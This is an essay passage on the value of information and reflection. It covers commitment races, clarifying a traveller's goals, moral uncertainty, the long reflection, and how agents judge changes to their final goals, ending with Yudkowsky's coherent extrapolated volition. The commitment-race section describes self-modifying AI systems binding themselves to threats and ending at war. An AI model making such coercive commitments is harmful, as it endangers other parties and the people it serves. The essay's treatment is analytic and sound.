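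Philosophers draw different lessons from the exceptions. Some count the theorem in favour of expected utility theory, because looking before one leaps is common sense. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls Good's conclusion "clearly false". Neth keeps expected utility theory and rejects only the assumption of certainty. Neth's position seems the most useful for an agent deciding how much to think, because it leads to a simple repair. The agent replaces the best act given E with the act it expects to choose after learning E, as in the racegoer's sum above. It can also try to make mistakes less likely. For example, the racegoer might write down "rain: A, sun: B" before hearing the forecast and ask a friend to place the bet.

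The repair still assumes that the agent's values stay fixed, and Neth sets aside cases in which learning changes them. An agent that questions a final goal is in one of those cases, so Good's theorem does not guarantee that further thought is harmless.

### Races to commit

Even thinking that takes no time or resources can also be harmful, because other agents may react to it. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if resisting would be worse, even if the threat was outrageous. It will also threaten others if it expects them to give in. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit itself before the others do.

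The standard illustration is chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's:

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **A goes straight** | 4, 1 | −10, −10 |

If A throws away the steering wheel in full view of B, B's best reply is to swerve, and A gets 4. But if both drivers throw away their wheels before either sees what the other has done, they crash.

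Suppose the drivers agree to both swerve if neither has committed, and that B commits with probability p. A's expected value is 4(1 − p) − 10p = 4 − 14p from committing at once, and 2(1 − p) + p = 2 − p from waiting to see what B does. A should therefore commit if p is below 2/13, or about 15%. If each driver commits with exactly that probability, neither can gain by changing. They then crash about 2.4% of the time, and each expects about 1.85. Both would be better off if neither could commit, since each would then get 2.

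In such a race, what each agent knows about the other when it commits matters more than who moves first. A driver who studies the opponent may learn that the opponent has already committed, and will then have to swerve. But the opponent gains nothing by committing if the driver is known never to look. Good's proof does not apply here, even though looking takes no time or effort, because looking changes how the opponent behaves.

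Kokotajlo worries most about AI systems that can rewrite their own code. In his example, two of them think briefly about game theory and then bind themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. They use different mathematical rules for a fair bargain, so one counts it as bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other to demand more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they end up at war.

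The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions can recommend quite different splits. Suppose Ann and Bob can share $10 if they agree and get nothing otherwise, and Bob can accept at most $5. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, so each gets $5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most they could get, which is $10 for Ann and $5 for Bob, so Ann gets $6.67 and Bob gets $3.33. If Ann has committed to the second rule and Bob to the first, their demands add up to $11.67, and each thinks the other is trying to bully them into accepting less than a fair share.

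Kokotajlo argues that even capable agents may fail to foresee such clashes and choose better commitments, because the race pushes them to commit before they have become wise enough. They have a reason to keep learning, but the pressure to act before others do could outweigh it. He also thinks threats may be more dangerous between AI systems than between people, because a system that can alter its own code can make its threats more credible. Still, he was not certain that the problem is a big one. It matters only where agents can observe or predict each other's commitments and have a lot to gain from them, so an assistant booking a flight can largely ignore it.

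Several solutions have been suggested, and each has a problem. Agents could agree that no commitment binds until after a waiting period, during which anyone may withdraw, but they might then race to exploit the waiting period. An agent could also promise to cooperate with anyone who makes the same promise, but to use that promise well it has to think about what the others will do, which the race discourages.

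A post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, offered a simpler answer for artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. It argued that an agent could avoid being influenced by others by making its own commitment before simulating them. Within days, the post's author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and hoped only that agents could keep a small clash between commitments from growing into a disaster.

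Ann and Bob could do this by adding a clause to their commitments under which, if their demands clash, each receives only what the other's demand leaves over. Ann would get $5 and Bob $3.33, and they would waste $1.67 instead of the whole $10. Neither could gain by demanding more, because in a clash each one's share depends only on the other's demand. They would still have to adopt the clause before they met, so each would need to think that far ahead before committing to a rule.

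## What is it worth to get clearer about an uncertain goal?

The calculations so far have treated the agent's goal as known. The assistant didn't know whether a fare included a checked bag, but it knew what a bag was worth to the traveller. If it is unsure what the traveller wants, it can treat the goal as one more unknown fact, give each possibility a probability, and work out what clarifying the goal is worth in the same way as it would for checking the fare rules. This works only when there is a settled goal to find out, as there usually is with a traveller.

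### Thinking compared with asking

Suppose a traveller asks an assistant for a cheap flight. The assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that the traveller cares only about a low price, and a 30% chance that the traveller wants an easy journey. It can book the cheapest flight, which has two long stops, or a moderately priced one with a better route.

| | Low price (0.7) | Easy journey (0.3) | Average |
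|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest flight | 10 | −10 | 4 |
| Moderate flight | 4 | 8 | 5.2 |

If the assistant has to act now, it should book the moderate flight, even though the traveller probably wants the cheapest one. If it knew the goal for certain, it could pick the right flight in either case, which would be worth

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4.

Certainty therefore adds 4.2. A question that is sure to get a correct answer is worth asking if its drawbacks, including the traveller's time and any irritation, add up to less than that.

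The assistant could also think privately, for example by rereading the request and looking at past trips. If this gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever goal is the true one, the result is worth

0.7 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4) + 0.3 × (0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (−10)) = 7.48,

a gain of 2.28. Asking gains 1.92 more than thinking, so the assistant should ask unless a question costs over 1.92 more than private reflection does.

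In this example, a method that is right with probability r gains 9.6r − 5.4. The gain is 0.36 at 60% and falls to zero at about 56%, where the result is too weak to justify switching flights. The formula also applies to asking travellers what they want. If they describe their wishes correctly 95% of the time, asking gains 3.72.

Thinking for longer may not close the gap. A second reading of the same message will probably repeat the mistakes of the first, whereas a question brings in evidence the assistant didn't have. (The off-switch game, a model of whether a machine should let people turn it off, relies on a similar advantage of consulting a person.)

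Sometimes an assistant should think before deciding whether to ask a question. Suppose asking lowers the payoff by 2 and thinking lowers it by almost nothing. If thinking suggests that the goal is a low price, the assistant will be about 90% sure, and the answer to a question will be worth only 1.74, so it shouldn't ask. If thinking suggests that the goal is an easy journey, the assistant will be only 63% sure, because it started out expecting the goal to be a low price. The answer is then worth 2.21, so it should ask.

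### When clarification matters most

Asking is most valuable when the two flights look equally good, which happens when the probability of the low-price goal is 75%. A certain answer is then worth 4.5. At 50%, where the assistant is most unsure of the goal, the answer is worth only 3 because the moderate flight is well ahead. As with the fare rules, the answer would be worth nothing if the same flight were best under both goals.

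The value of getting clearer about a goal rises in proportion to the stakes. If every number in the table were ten times as large, certainty would be worth 42, but answering a question would be no more trouble than before. The value also grows when later decisions depend on the same goal. One answer could be worth up to 84 over twenty similar trips. But if the traveller's reaction to the first trip would reveal the goal anyway, asking beforehand improves only the first trip.

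An option that is good whatever the goal turns out to be makes certainty less valuable. If a third flight were worth 9 to either kind of traveller, the assistant could book it, and certainty would add only 0.7. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) looks for options like this for whole societies. It starts from the philosopher John Rawls's idea of primary goods, such as health and freedom of thought, which rational people want whatever else they want. The equivalents for a society might include scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. People who disagree about the best future could still work together on these.

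### Choices that cannot be undone

Getting clearer about a goal cannot improve an irreversible choice that has already been made. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies this problem for wilderness that developers want to build on. Planners who preserve the land can still develop it if they later learn that people care little about it, but they cannot restore it once it is developed. Preservation therefore has an extra value, called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

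For example, a town can build in a valley now or in ten years. The buildings would be worth 7 per decade. The wild valley will turn out to be worth either 2 or 10 per decade to the townspeople, with equal probability, and they will know which by the end of the first decade.

| Plan | Worth over two decades |
|---|---|
| Build now | 7 + 7 = 14 |
| Never build | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| Wait ten years, then build regardless | 6 + 7 = 13 |
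| Wait ten years, then decide | 6 + ½ × 7 + ½ × 10 = 14.5 |

A town that ignored the chance to learn would build now. Learning adds 1.5 to the value of waiting, which makes waiting the best plan. This 1.5 is the quasi-option value. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes it from the net value of preservation, which is how much more waiting is worth than building now when the planners expect to learn. In the valley, the net value is only 0.5, because waiting is worth 14.5 and building now is worth 14.

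The net figure should settle the decision. If the buildings were worth 8 per decade, building now would yield 16 and waiting to decide would yield 15, so the town should build at once, even though learning would still have some value. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) found that some of the standard conclusions change when planners can choose how much to develop, instead of having to develop everything or nothing.

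An assistant can sometimes make its choice reversible. If it books a refundable ticket on the moderate flight and can switch to the cheapest one at the same fare after the traveller replies, the booking is worth 9.4 instead of 5.2.

### The value of moral information

People can be unsure what matters morally even when they know all the relevant facts. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that people should value moral information in the same way as other information. They define moral information as anything that should change someone's confidence in a fundamental moral claim, including arguments and experiences.

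In their main example, the leader of a foundation has $10 million to give away. A malaria charity would use it to provide 100,000 years of healthy human life. A campaign against cages would use it to improve one year of life for each of 380 million hens. The leader is 99% sure that this improvement has no moral value, but thinks there is a 1% chance that each hen's better year is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. If it is, the campaign is worth 3.8 million healthy human years. The campaign's expected value is 1% of that, or 38,000 years, so the malaria charity is the better choice.

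If the leader could find out for certain whether the hens matter, there would be a 1% chance of gaining 3.7 million years by switching. That is worth 37,000 years on average, or $3.7 million at the malaria charity's prices. Less reliable study is worth less:

| Chance that study gives the right answer | Worth of studying first |
|---|---|
| 100% | $3.7 million |
| 90% | $2.3 million |
| 75% | $0.3 million |
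| 70% | nothing |

The value disappears at about 73%, well above the assistant's threshold of 56%. The leader starts nearly certain that the hens don't matter, so only strong evidence could change the grant.

An agent that pays for information out of a fixed budget can work out the largest share worth spending:

1 − (value without the information) / (value with it).

For the foundation with perfect information, this is 1 − 100,000/137,000, or 27%. MacAskill and colleagues also describe a student choosing between helping her family as a lawyer and saving lives abroad as a charity worker. By her own probabilities, a legal career is worth 660 units, and knowing how to weigh her family against strangers would raise the expected value of her choice to 1,127. She should be willing to give up at most 41% of a forty-year career, or just over sixteen years, for certainty, though a few years of study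 might teach her most of what she needs.

These examples show that moral study can be worth a great deal, but they depend on made-up probabilities and on how reliable the study is. A 90% success rate seems generous for a question on which philosophers still disagree, and nobody can simply supply the answer, as the traveller can. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that people estimate the rate from how often past study changed their minds and how much that affected their decisions. The philosopher Christian Tarsney objected that such changes may only show overconfidence in each new argument. MacAskill and colleagues accept that people often overreact to new arguments, but reply that overconfidence also leads people to keep views they should drop.

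Moral study would matter less if some options were safe on every moral view. Some philosophers have said this of vegetarianism, since hardly anyone thinks it is wrong to avoid meat. MacAskill and colleagues disagree, because buying beef leads farmers to raise more cattle, and on some views it is good to bring animals into existence if their lives are happy enough. A vegetarian diet might also use money that could do good elsewhere. If a strict one cost an extra $1.53 a week, the difference over forty years would be about $3,200, which was then the estimated cost of saving a life in a poor country.

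### The long reflection

The proposal for a "long reflection" applies similar reasoning to humanity as a whole. The philosopher Toby Ord set it out in *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then take its time to work out what is valuable before taking any large, irreversible step. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces a definition from the Global Priorities Institute that gives spreading to the stars as an example of such a step. Supporters have suggested that the reflection could last anywhere from centuries to a million years.

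The case for waiting rests on the size of the stakes. *For A Deep Reflection* points out that if people had settled space a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them, and argues that we have little reason to think our own generation is free of equally serious errors. The loss from delay might also be small by comparison. Ord has calculated that humanity could wait up to millions of years before losing an appreciable fraction of what it could achieve.

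But waiting can be dangerous. Suppose reflection would double the expected value of the future, but each year of waiting carried a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that acting at once would have avoided. After about 690 years, the chance of surviving the wait would fall below one half, so waiting any longer would be worse than not waiting at all. This is a good reason to put safety first, as Ord does. According to *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, critics reply that making humanity so safe would itself require some of the irreversible decisions that the reflection was meant to inform, for example about global governance and space settlement.

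The economist Robin Hanson attacked the proposal on other grounds in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021). He argued that many small choices add up, within a few decades, to practically irreversible changes, and that preventing such changes for centuries would take something like a world government. He also argued that people might come to see a static world as ideal, and that if a small group could veto any change, the arrangement might never end.

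Ord replied in the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction* that this criticism was a straw man, because the proposal would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy. His reply answers the claim that the long reflection would freeze ordinary life, but it does not fully answer Hanson. Preventing even a few radical steps for thousands of years would take strong worldwide coordination, and small changes could still close off options in the meantime.

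More time also may not produce better answers. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai (2026) argues that people are bad at philosophy, don't realise how bad they are, and are easy to manipulate. If so, reflection may be too unreliable to be worth much until people correct these flaws. Ord largely agrees and sees correcting them as part of the long reflection. He draws hope from the moral progress of the last three thousand years.

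*For A Deep Reflection* suggests that AI could compress the work into a few years. One reader objected that long reasoning accumulates errors if it is never tested against the world. If an argument has ten steps and each has an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 35%. Faster thinking wouldn't remove this problem, so some of the reflection would probably have to be done through small, reversible experiments.

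### Comparing stakes across goals

All these sums compare what is at stake if one goal is right with what is at stake if another is. In the flight example, the moderate flight gains 18 over the cheapest if the traveller wants an easy journey and loses 6 if the traveller wants a low price. Multiplying every number in one column by the same positive amount leaves the traveller's preferences under that goal unchanged, but it can change the assistant's decision. Here are the results of rescaling the easy-journey column:

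| Easy-journey numbers multiplied by | Cheapest flight | Moderate flight | Value of certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 3.04 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 4 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 7.6 | 4.2 |

The assistant can deal with this by asking "How much extra would you pay to avoid a long stop?" rather than "Do you care more about price or comfort?" Only the first question puts both goals on the same scale, money.

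Moral theories have no such common unit of value. MacAskill and colleagues show how much this matters with a simplified choice between chicken and a vegetarian meal. In their version of ordinary morality, human welfare matters 10,000 times as much as animal welfare. Someone who comes to think the two matter equally could either raise the value of animal welfare to the human level or lower the value of human welfare to the animal level.

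| | Ordinary morality | Equal, animals raised | Equal, humans lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat chicken | 99 | −9,900 | −0.99 |
| Eat vegetarian | 10 | 10 | 0.001 |

If the diner is unsure between ordinary morality and the version that raises animals' value to that of humans, even a 1% chance that animals are equal is enough to rule out the chicken. With the version that lowers humans' value to that of animals, the chance would have to be nearly 99%. The value of further thought also depends heavily on the version. At a 10% chance of equality, finding out the truth is worth about 80 units with the first version and 0.1 with the second.

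Sceptics conclude that comparisons between moral theories are never, or almost never, possible. They argue, among other things, that the unit in which a theory measures value is arbitrary, and that comparisons that seem natural can let one theory outweigh the others even when it is very unlikely to be true. The philosopher Brian Hedden considered a policy that would raise the population from 6 to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If the present average is one unit, total happiness rises by 6 billion units and average happiness falls by half a unit. An agent who compared the two theories this way would have to adopt the policy unless it was more than 99.99999999% sure that only the average matters. Some sceptics think the agent should simply follow the theory it finds most likely, but then it would ignore even an obvious difference in stakes.

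Structuralists give every theory equal influence by putting them all on a common scale, for instance by making the gap between the best and worst options the same on each theory. In the flight example, the gaps of 6 and 18 would become equal. The assistant would then book the cheapest flight, because that suits the more likely goal.

MacAskill and colleagues object that more can be at stake on one theory than on another. Their example is a woman who used to value her family's welfare above that of strangers and now values everyone's equally. She might have decided that her family matters less than she thought, or that strangers matter as much as her family always did. More is at stake on the second view, but both views rank her options in the same way, so a structural rule has to treat them as identical.

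Their own approach is to look for common ground between theories. If two theories agree about human welfare and differ only about animals, for example, the value of a human life can fix the scale. Where the agent finds no common ground, they fall back on a structural rule that gives each theory's values the same statistical spread. This seems the best of the three approaches, because it uses information about stakes where there is any. But it can produce too many scales, as the chicken example shows, and the agent then has to divide its confidence among them.

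If the diner gives each version of the equal view a 5% chance, the version that raises the value of animals determines what the diner should do, because much more is at stake if it is true. MacAskill and colleagues find this kind of result plausible up to a point. They are more hesitant when the high-stakes version is very unlikely, because a theory the agent hardly believes could then determine what it does.

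## By what standard can an agent judge a change in its final goals?

An assistant that is unsure what a traveller wants can treat the traveller's wish as a fact to discover. A change of final goal is harder to assess. The lawyer who asks whether professional success deserves its place in her life may have no settled answer to discover. She wants to know whether caring less about success would be an improvement or a loss, but she would normally judge that by the goals she is now questioning.

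### Two scores that settle nothing

The value of computation scores an agent's choices, before and after more thought, with the agent's utility function. If the thinking may change that function, there are two functions to choose from, U_old and U_new. Let a be the best action by the old function and b the best action by the new one. Then

U_old(b) − U_old(a) ≤ 0, and U_new(b) − U_new(a) ≥ 0.

Both lines are true whatever the goals are, simply because a is best by the old function and b is best by the new one. Scored by the old goals, the change of action can never be a gain. Scored by the new goals, it can never be a loss. Suppose the lawyer can either work towards a partnership or cut her hours and see more of her children:

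| | Her present goals | Her goals after reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership | 10 | 5 |
| Shorter hours | 4 | 9 |

A change of mind would leave her 6 worse off by her present goals and 4 better off by her later goals. She can't tell from these numbers whether the later goals are better, because she could get the same pattern if reflection turned her into a fanatic.

An agent judging by its old goals can still favour a change that has other benefits. A shopkeeper who cares only about money might try to become honest for its own sake, if customers can tell and will pay more. But he is then judging the change by how much money it brings, and he has no reason to ask whether money should be the standard.

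Some changes in preference don't raise the problem. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, recalls telling his brother, who loathed broccoli, that he might learn to like it. His brother asked why he would want to, since he would then eat broccoli, and he hated it. The reply is absurd because he cares about enjoying his food, and he would still care about that if his tastes changed. In the lawyer's case, it is harder to find anything that stays the same. She could say that she has always wanted to get whatever she values at the time. But Pettigrew objects that someone who judged only by that standard would have to adopt any values that were easier to satisfy, however far from her own.

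An agent's later approval of a change in its goals is not a safe guide either. Paul and Sunstein raised this problem for nudges, which steer people towards one option without forbidding the others. One test of a nudge is whether people approve of it later, but as Pettigrew explains, they may approve only because the nudge led to an experience that changed their values.

The agent could instead ask which goals it wants to have. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness and thinks joking is a waste of time, but would like to care a little less about seriousness. Giang can use that wish to decide whether to spend more time with a friend who jokes more. But such wishes often change along with the goals they are about. Someone who doesn't want children may be glad not to want them, and after becoming a parent may be just as glad to want them. Appealing to wishes about those wishes raises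 the same question again.

### Reasoning only about means

One response is to deny that anyone deliberates about final goals. Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people deliberate about what promotes their ends, not about the ends themselves. A doctor, for example, does not deliberate about whether to heal. On one reading, Aristotle meant that reason can only find means. David Hume defended a similar view in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where he allowed that a desire can be unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that will not work.

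Correcting false beliefs can change an agent's goals considerably. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, imagines a man who wants his new puppy to be happy, not knowing that it is a simple robot with no feelings. If he knew, he would stop caring about its happiness.

On Hume's view, the lawyer should check the beliefs behind her ambition, such as how much partners enjoy their work, and then stop. She can use the ordinary value of computation to decide how long to spend on this, because her final goals stay fixed. This is the clearest stopping rule of any of the positions. But if she knows all the facts and is still torn between success and her family, she can do little on this view except find out which she wants more.

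### Making a vague end specific

Other philosophers have argued that people do reason about ends, mostly by working out what those ends involve. Aurel Kolnai's *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962) argues for this partly on the ground that choosing between means makes people weigh the other things they care about. In the 1970s, David Wiggins argued that Aristotle had been misread, because the Greek phrase often translated as "means" covers anything that contributes to an end, including whatever would count as achieving it. Someone who wants an interesting holiday, for example, has to decide what would count as one, such as a week of walking in the Alps, before choosing a means to it, such as a plane ticket.

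Henry Richardson developed the idea in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). An agent specifies an end by adding detail to it, such as when, where and how to pursue it, so that achieving the specific end is still a way of achieving the original one. The original end is therefore the standard for judging the change. The lawyer might specify professional success as doing excellent work for clients who need it, and find that she can do this while working fewer hours. The assistant that sent a hospital's donations to a water project would fail to meet the standard, because paying for clean water is not a way of raising money for a hospital.

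An end can have several acceptable specifications, and Richardson advised choosing the one that makes the agent's ends fit together best. The agent can stop once its end is definite enough to choose between the options it has. This seems a good account of most everyday thinking about goals, and of how an assistant should interpret a request. It is less useful to someone deciding whether to give up an end altogether.

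### Looking for coherence

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described a method in which every judgment and principle is open to revision. A person starts with the moral judgments people are most confident about and looks for principles that would account for them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, the person can revise either one. They continue until the principles and judgments agree, a state Rawls called reflective equilibrium.

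Carlsmith gives the example of Giovanni, who believes that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit. Giovanni also believes that it is fine to buy such a suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. He can't consistently hold all three beliefs, and if he had to drop one, he would drop the belief that the cases are alike.

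An agent's existing goals can sometimes justify seeking coherence. Suppose a woman prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, and will pay $10 to swap a holiday for one she prefers. After three swaps, she has the holiday she started with and $30 less. She has a reason to make her preferences consistent, whichever city she then ranks first.

But coherence rarely determines which goals to keep. Giovanni could restore consistency by dropping any of his three beliefs, and someone else might decide that buying the suit is wrong. Perfectly coherent goals can also be terrible. *Subjectivism and moral authority* describes an imaginary machine, Clippy, that would still want to make as many paperclips as possible after exhaustive reflection of this kind.

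An agent can also judge that it ought to value something without yet valuing it. Callard's *The Problem of Self-Creation* (2018) describes a feminist who realises that her values commit her to a form of political activism she doesn't yet care about. Callard also points out how hard it is to test a value from a neutral standpoint. If the feminist asks whether feminism is worthwhile, she answers as a feminist, and if she asks instead whether someone with all her other values should adopt it, she learns about someone else.

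A person using Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium can stop deliberating when their judgments and principles agree, and resume when a new case brings them into conflict. They can stop earlier if every plausible way of resolving the conflict leads to the same action. At equilibrium, they have removed the conflicts they noticed, but someone who began with different convictions might have reached a different equilibrium.

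### What a fully informed self would want

A standard outside both the old goals and the new ones would avoid the problem of the two scores. Richard Brandt proposed one in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He counted a desire as rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton's standard, from 1986, is what a person would want their actual self to want if they were fully informed and rational. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels miserable and craves milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would be hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead.

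The lawyer could use this standard without favoring either her present or her later self. A change in her goals is an improvement if it brings them closer to what her fully informed self would want for her. Her true goal is then a kind of fact, so she can use the ordinary value of computation to decide when to stop investigating it.

The standard has a problem if there is no single thing that the informed self would want. David Velleman argued in 1988 that the same facts can move people differently depending on how the facts are presented. A film of an operation and a written description of it may be equally accurate, yet only the film may put someone off surgery. Brandt's test therefore needs a single correct way of presenting the facts, which may not exist.

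David Sobel objected in 1994 that nobody could compare all the lives open to them from the inside. Part of what it is like to live in a remote village may be not knowing about other ways to live, and a fully informed person can't have that experience while remembering all the others. If the person experiences the lives one after another, the order may affect their judgment. In 1995, Connie Rosati questioned the informed self's authority. Someone who had experienced so many lives might have a very different character from the actual person, who could reasonably ask why the informed self's preferences should determine what is good for her.

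These objections don't apply to Lonnie's case, because he lacks only one fact and would be much the same person after learning it. The theory works best for small corrections like his and becomes less reliable as the informed self grows less like the actual one. An agent that accepts the theory therefore has a reason to stop adding to its imagined adviser's knowledge before the adviser becomes unrecognisable, even if the adviser still lacks some information.

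### Changes nobody can foresee

All these methods assume that an agent can examine a new goal before adopting it. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that an agent can't do this for some of life's largest choices. In a later paper on the book, Paul (2019) uses the example of an invitation from Dracula to become a vampire. Someone considering the invitation can learn everything humans know about vampires but still won't know what being one is like.

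An experience can teach people something they could not have learned without it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of tasting durian, a pungent fruit, for the first time. An experience can also change a person's core values, as parenthood often does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reserves the term for experiences that do both. An agent considering such an experience can't fill in the utilities in the formula because it doesn't yet know what the experience is like. It is also unsure whether to use the utilities it has now or those it would have afterward, since the experience would change its values.

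Paul suggested that people can choose instead by asking whether they want to discover who they would become. On her account, reflecting in advance stops being useful fairly early. Someone deciding whether to have a child can learn a lot from parents about money and sleep, but another year of thought won't reveal what it would be like to love that child. Pettigrew disagrees about how much this ignorance matters, and thinks the change in values is a problem even for someone who knows exactly what to expect.

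Callard uses the word "aspiration" for trying to acquire a value one doesn't yet have, as when a student takes a music class hoping to come to love classical music. Aspiration seems to face a dilemma, which Callard adapts from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If the new value follows from values the student already has, she hasn't really changed. If it doesn't, the change came from luck or outside influence and is not her own work.

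Callard answers by reversing the usual order of authority. The student judges her present efforts by the person she is trying to become, whom she understands only dimly, rather than judging that person by her present values. She acts partly for something she can appreciate now, such as a piece that moved her at a concert, and partly for a value she will fully grasp only later. Teachers and friends who already love music help her come to grasp it.

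This account describes many real changes better than the idea that people choose values from a list, but it is a weak test of whether a change is good. A recruit to a cult may also begin with an attractive glimpse of its values, follow the guidance of committed members and later feel that this was what he wanted all along. The student can protect herself by checking whether the value makes more sense as she learns more, and by keeping up friendships with people who don't share it.

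Callard's account gives no point at which deliberation should end and action begin, because the student does most of her thinking by listening and practising. Callard describes the student as unable to be sure that she even wants the value until she has acquired it. If the student waits for reflection to justify the whole change, she will never start.

### Weighing past, present and future selves

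Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a group of selves with different values. The person scores each option by a weighted average of how much their past, present and future selves would value its outcome. Using only present values would let the present self override the others and leave the person unable to move beyond its narrow outlook, but using only future values would make it too easy to abandon what one cares about.

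In his main example, Aneri is choosing between jobs as a conservation officer and a police officer. She now values conformity only slightly more than making her own decisions, so the conservation job suits her better. But studies suggest that police training makes recruits value conformity more, and she would then like police work very much.

| | Past self | Present self | Future self in that job |
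|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation officer | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Police officer | 2 | 2 | 18 |

If her future self as a police officer has weight w, the police job is worth

2 × (1 − w) + 18 × w = 2 + 16w.

The conservation job scores 6, so she should join the police if w is above ¼. Police work scores 5.2 when w is 0.2, so she should turn it down, and 6.8 when w is 0.3, so she should take it.

Giving all three selves equal weight would put police work ahead, at about 7.3. Pettigrew shows why equal weights are dangerous by applying the same calculation to an unjust society. Suppose living with the injustice is worth 2 to someone now, and they could campaign to create a fairer society worth 6. If they could instead train themselves to love the injustice, their future self might value it at 18. Equal weights would favor the training, and Pettigrew calls this kind of conclusion "monstrous" in some cases.

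He therefore suggests giving less weight to selves whose relevant values are further from the present self's. He finds support in Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian nobleman who arranges to give his land to the peasants. The nobleman fears he will lose his ideals, so he makes his wife promise not to cancel the gift, even if he later asks her to. Parfit thinks she should keep her promise when the older man asks her to break it, as though he were no longer quite the person she made it to.

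Of all the positions, this one comes closest to a calculation an agent could carry out. An agent could treat further reflection like Aneri's police job, and stop when the selves it would probably lead to no longer raise the weighted total. But the result depends mostly on the weights. If they fall quickly with distance from present values, the present self mostly decides the outcome again, while the agent may reason its way to almost any goals if they fall slowly. The numbers for different selves also have to be on one scale, which is as hard to achieve as it was for different moral theories.

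### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky faced the same problem on a larger scale when he asked what goal to give an AI far more capable than people. If its programmers wrote down a few moral principles, any mistake in them might last forever. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that the AI should instead work out what humanity would want under better conditions, and act on that. He summarised it as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and had become more like the people we wish to be. Each part of the definition corrects a different fault:

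- **Knowing more.** Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so a well-informed Fred would ask for that.
- **Thinking faster.** With another week to think, someone might find a much simpler way to get what they want.
- **Being more the people we wish we were.** Fred plans to kill Steve and says it is to protect others. In fact he hates Steve, and he also wishes to be free of hatred. A Fred without the hatred would be horrified by the plan.
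- **Having grown up farther together.** People develop their values by living and arguing with others, so the AI should not imagine each of them thinking alone.

The AI would act where the results converge and people's wishes agree. It would count only the desires that people would want it to count, so it would leave out someone's hatred if that person would want it to.

Yudkowsky named three things that should make an AI cautious. Spread is how hard it is to predict what a person would come to want. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would complain whether or not they got a banana. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. They would readily agree if the distance were small but find the result incomprehensible if it were very large.

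He first proposed that a recommendation to act should lose force with distance much faster than a warning does. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That may be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason not to let anyone destroy the cheesecakes we have. While revising the essay, he decided that rules about how much agreement the AI needs before it acts might not belong in its starting instructions, because they could make those instructions too hard to improve.

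The proposal includes an unusually definite rule for when to stop. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the young AI must leave the question open rather than guess. It should then call a programmer, suspend its work or shut down safely. Where humanity's future depends on choices that people haven't made yet, the AI should keep their options open.

Yudkowsky was less sure whether present people should be able to reject the result. He considered appointing a "Last Judge" who would see the outcome and answer only yes or no. But he pointed out that many Americans of 1800, including most abolitionists, would have recoiled from interracial marriage in the America of 2000. So a judge's horror could come from either a mistake in the extrapolation or a fault in the judge.

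Goals may also fail to converge. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to settle a question about a mathematical game. Knowledge and upbringing seem to have created some of the scientist's goals, so different ways of growing up might create different ones. Yudkowsky granted that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different endpoints, each best by its own criterion. He found this acceptable as long as people ended up somewhere good.

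### Choosing between idealised selves

Carlsmith argues that people have a tangle of desires, habits and judgments, not a single list of goals that better conditions would reveal. On his view, different ways of improving those desires, habits and judgments may produce different goals. Suppose a novel contains no false statements or bad logic but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who read it would think it had opened her eyes, though beforehand she might call it brainwashing. Anyone trying to find out what she would want in ideal conditions must first decide whether those conditions include reading the book.

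She could try to choose the conditions for reflection without relying on anyone's values, by requiring full information. But facts alone can't resolve a conflict between two things she wants for their own sake. She could use the conditions she favours now, but she may be torn about those too, and she would be exempting her present opinions about reflection from criticism. Or she could use the conditions that her idealised self would favour, but that is circular, since a process that brainwashed her into wanting only paperclips might produce a self that approved of it.

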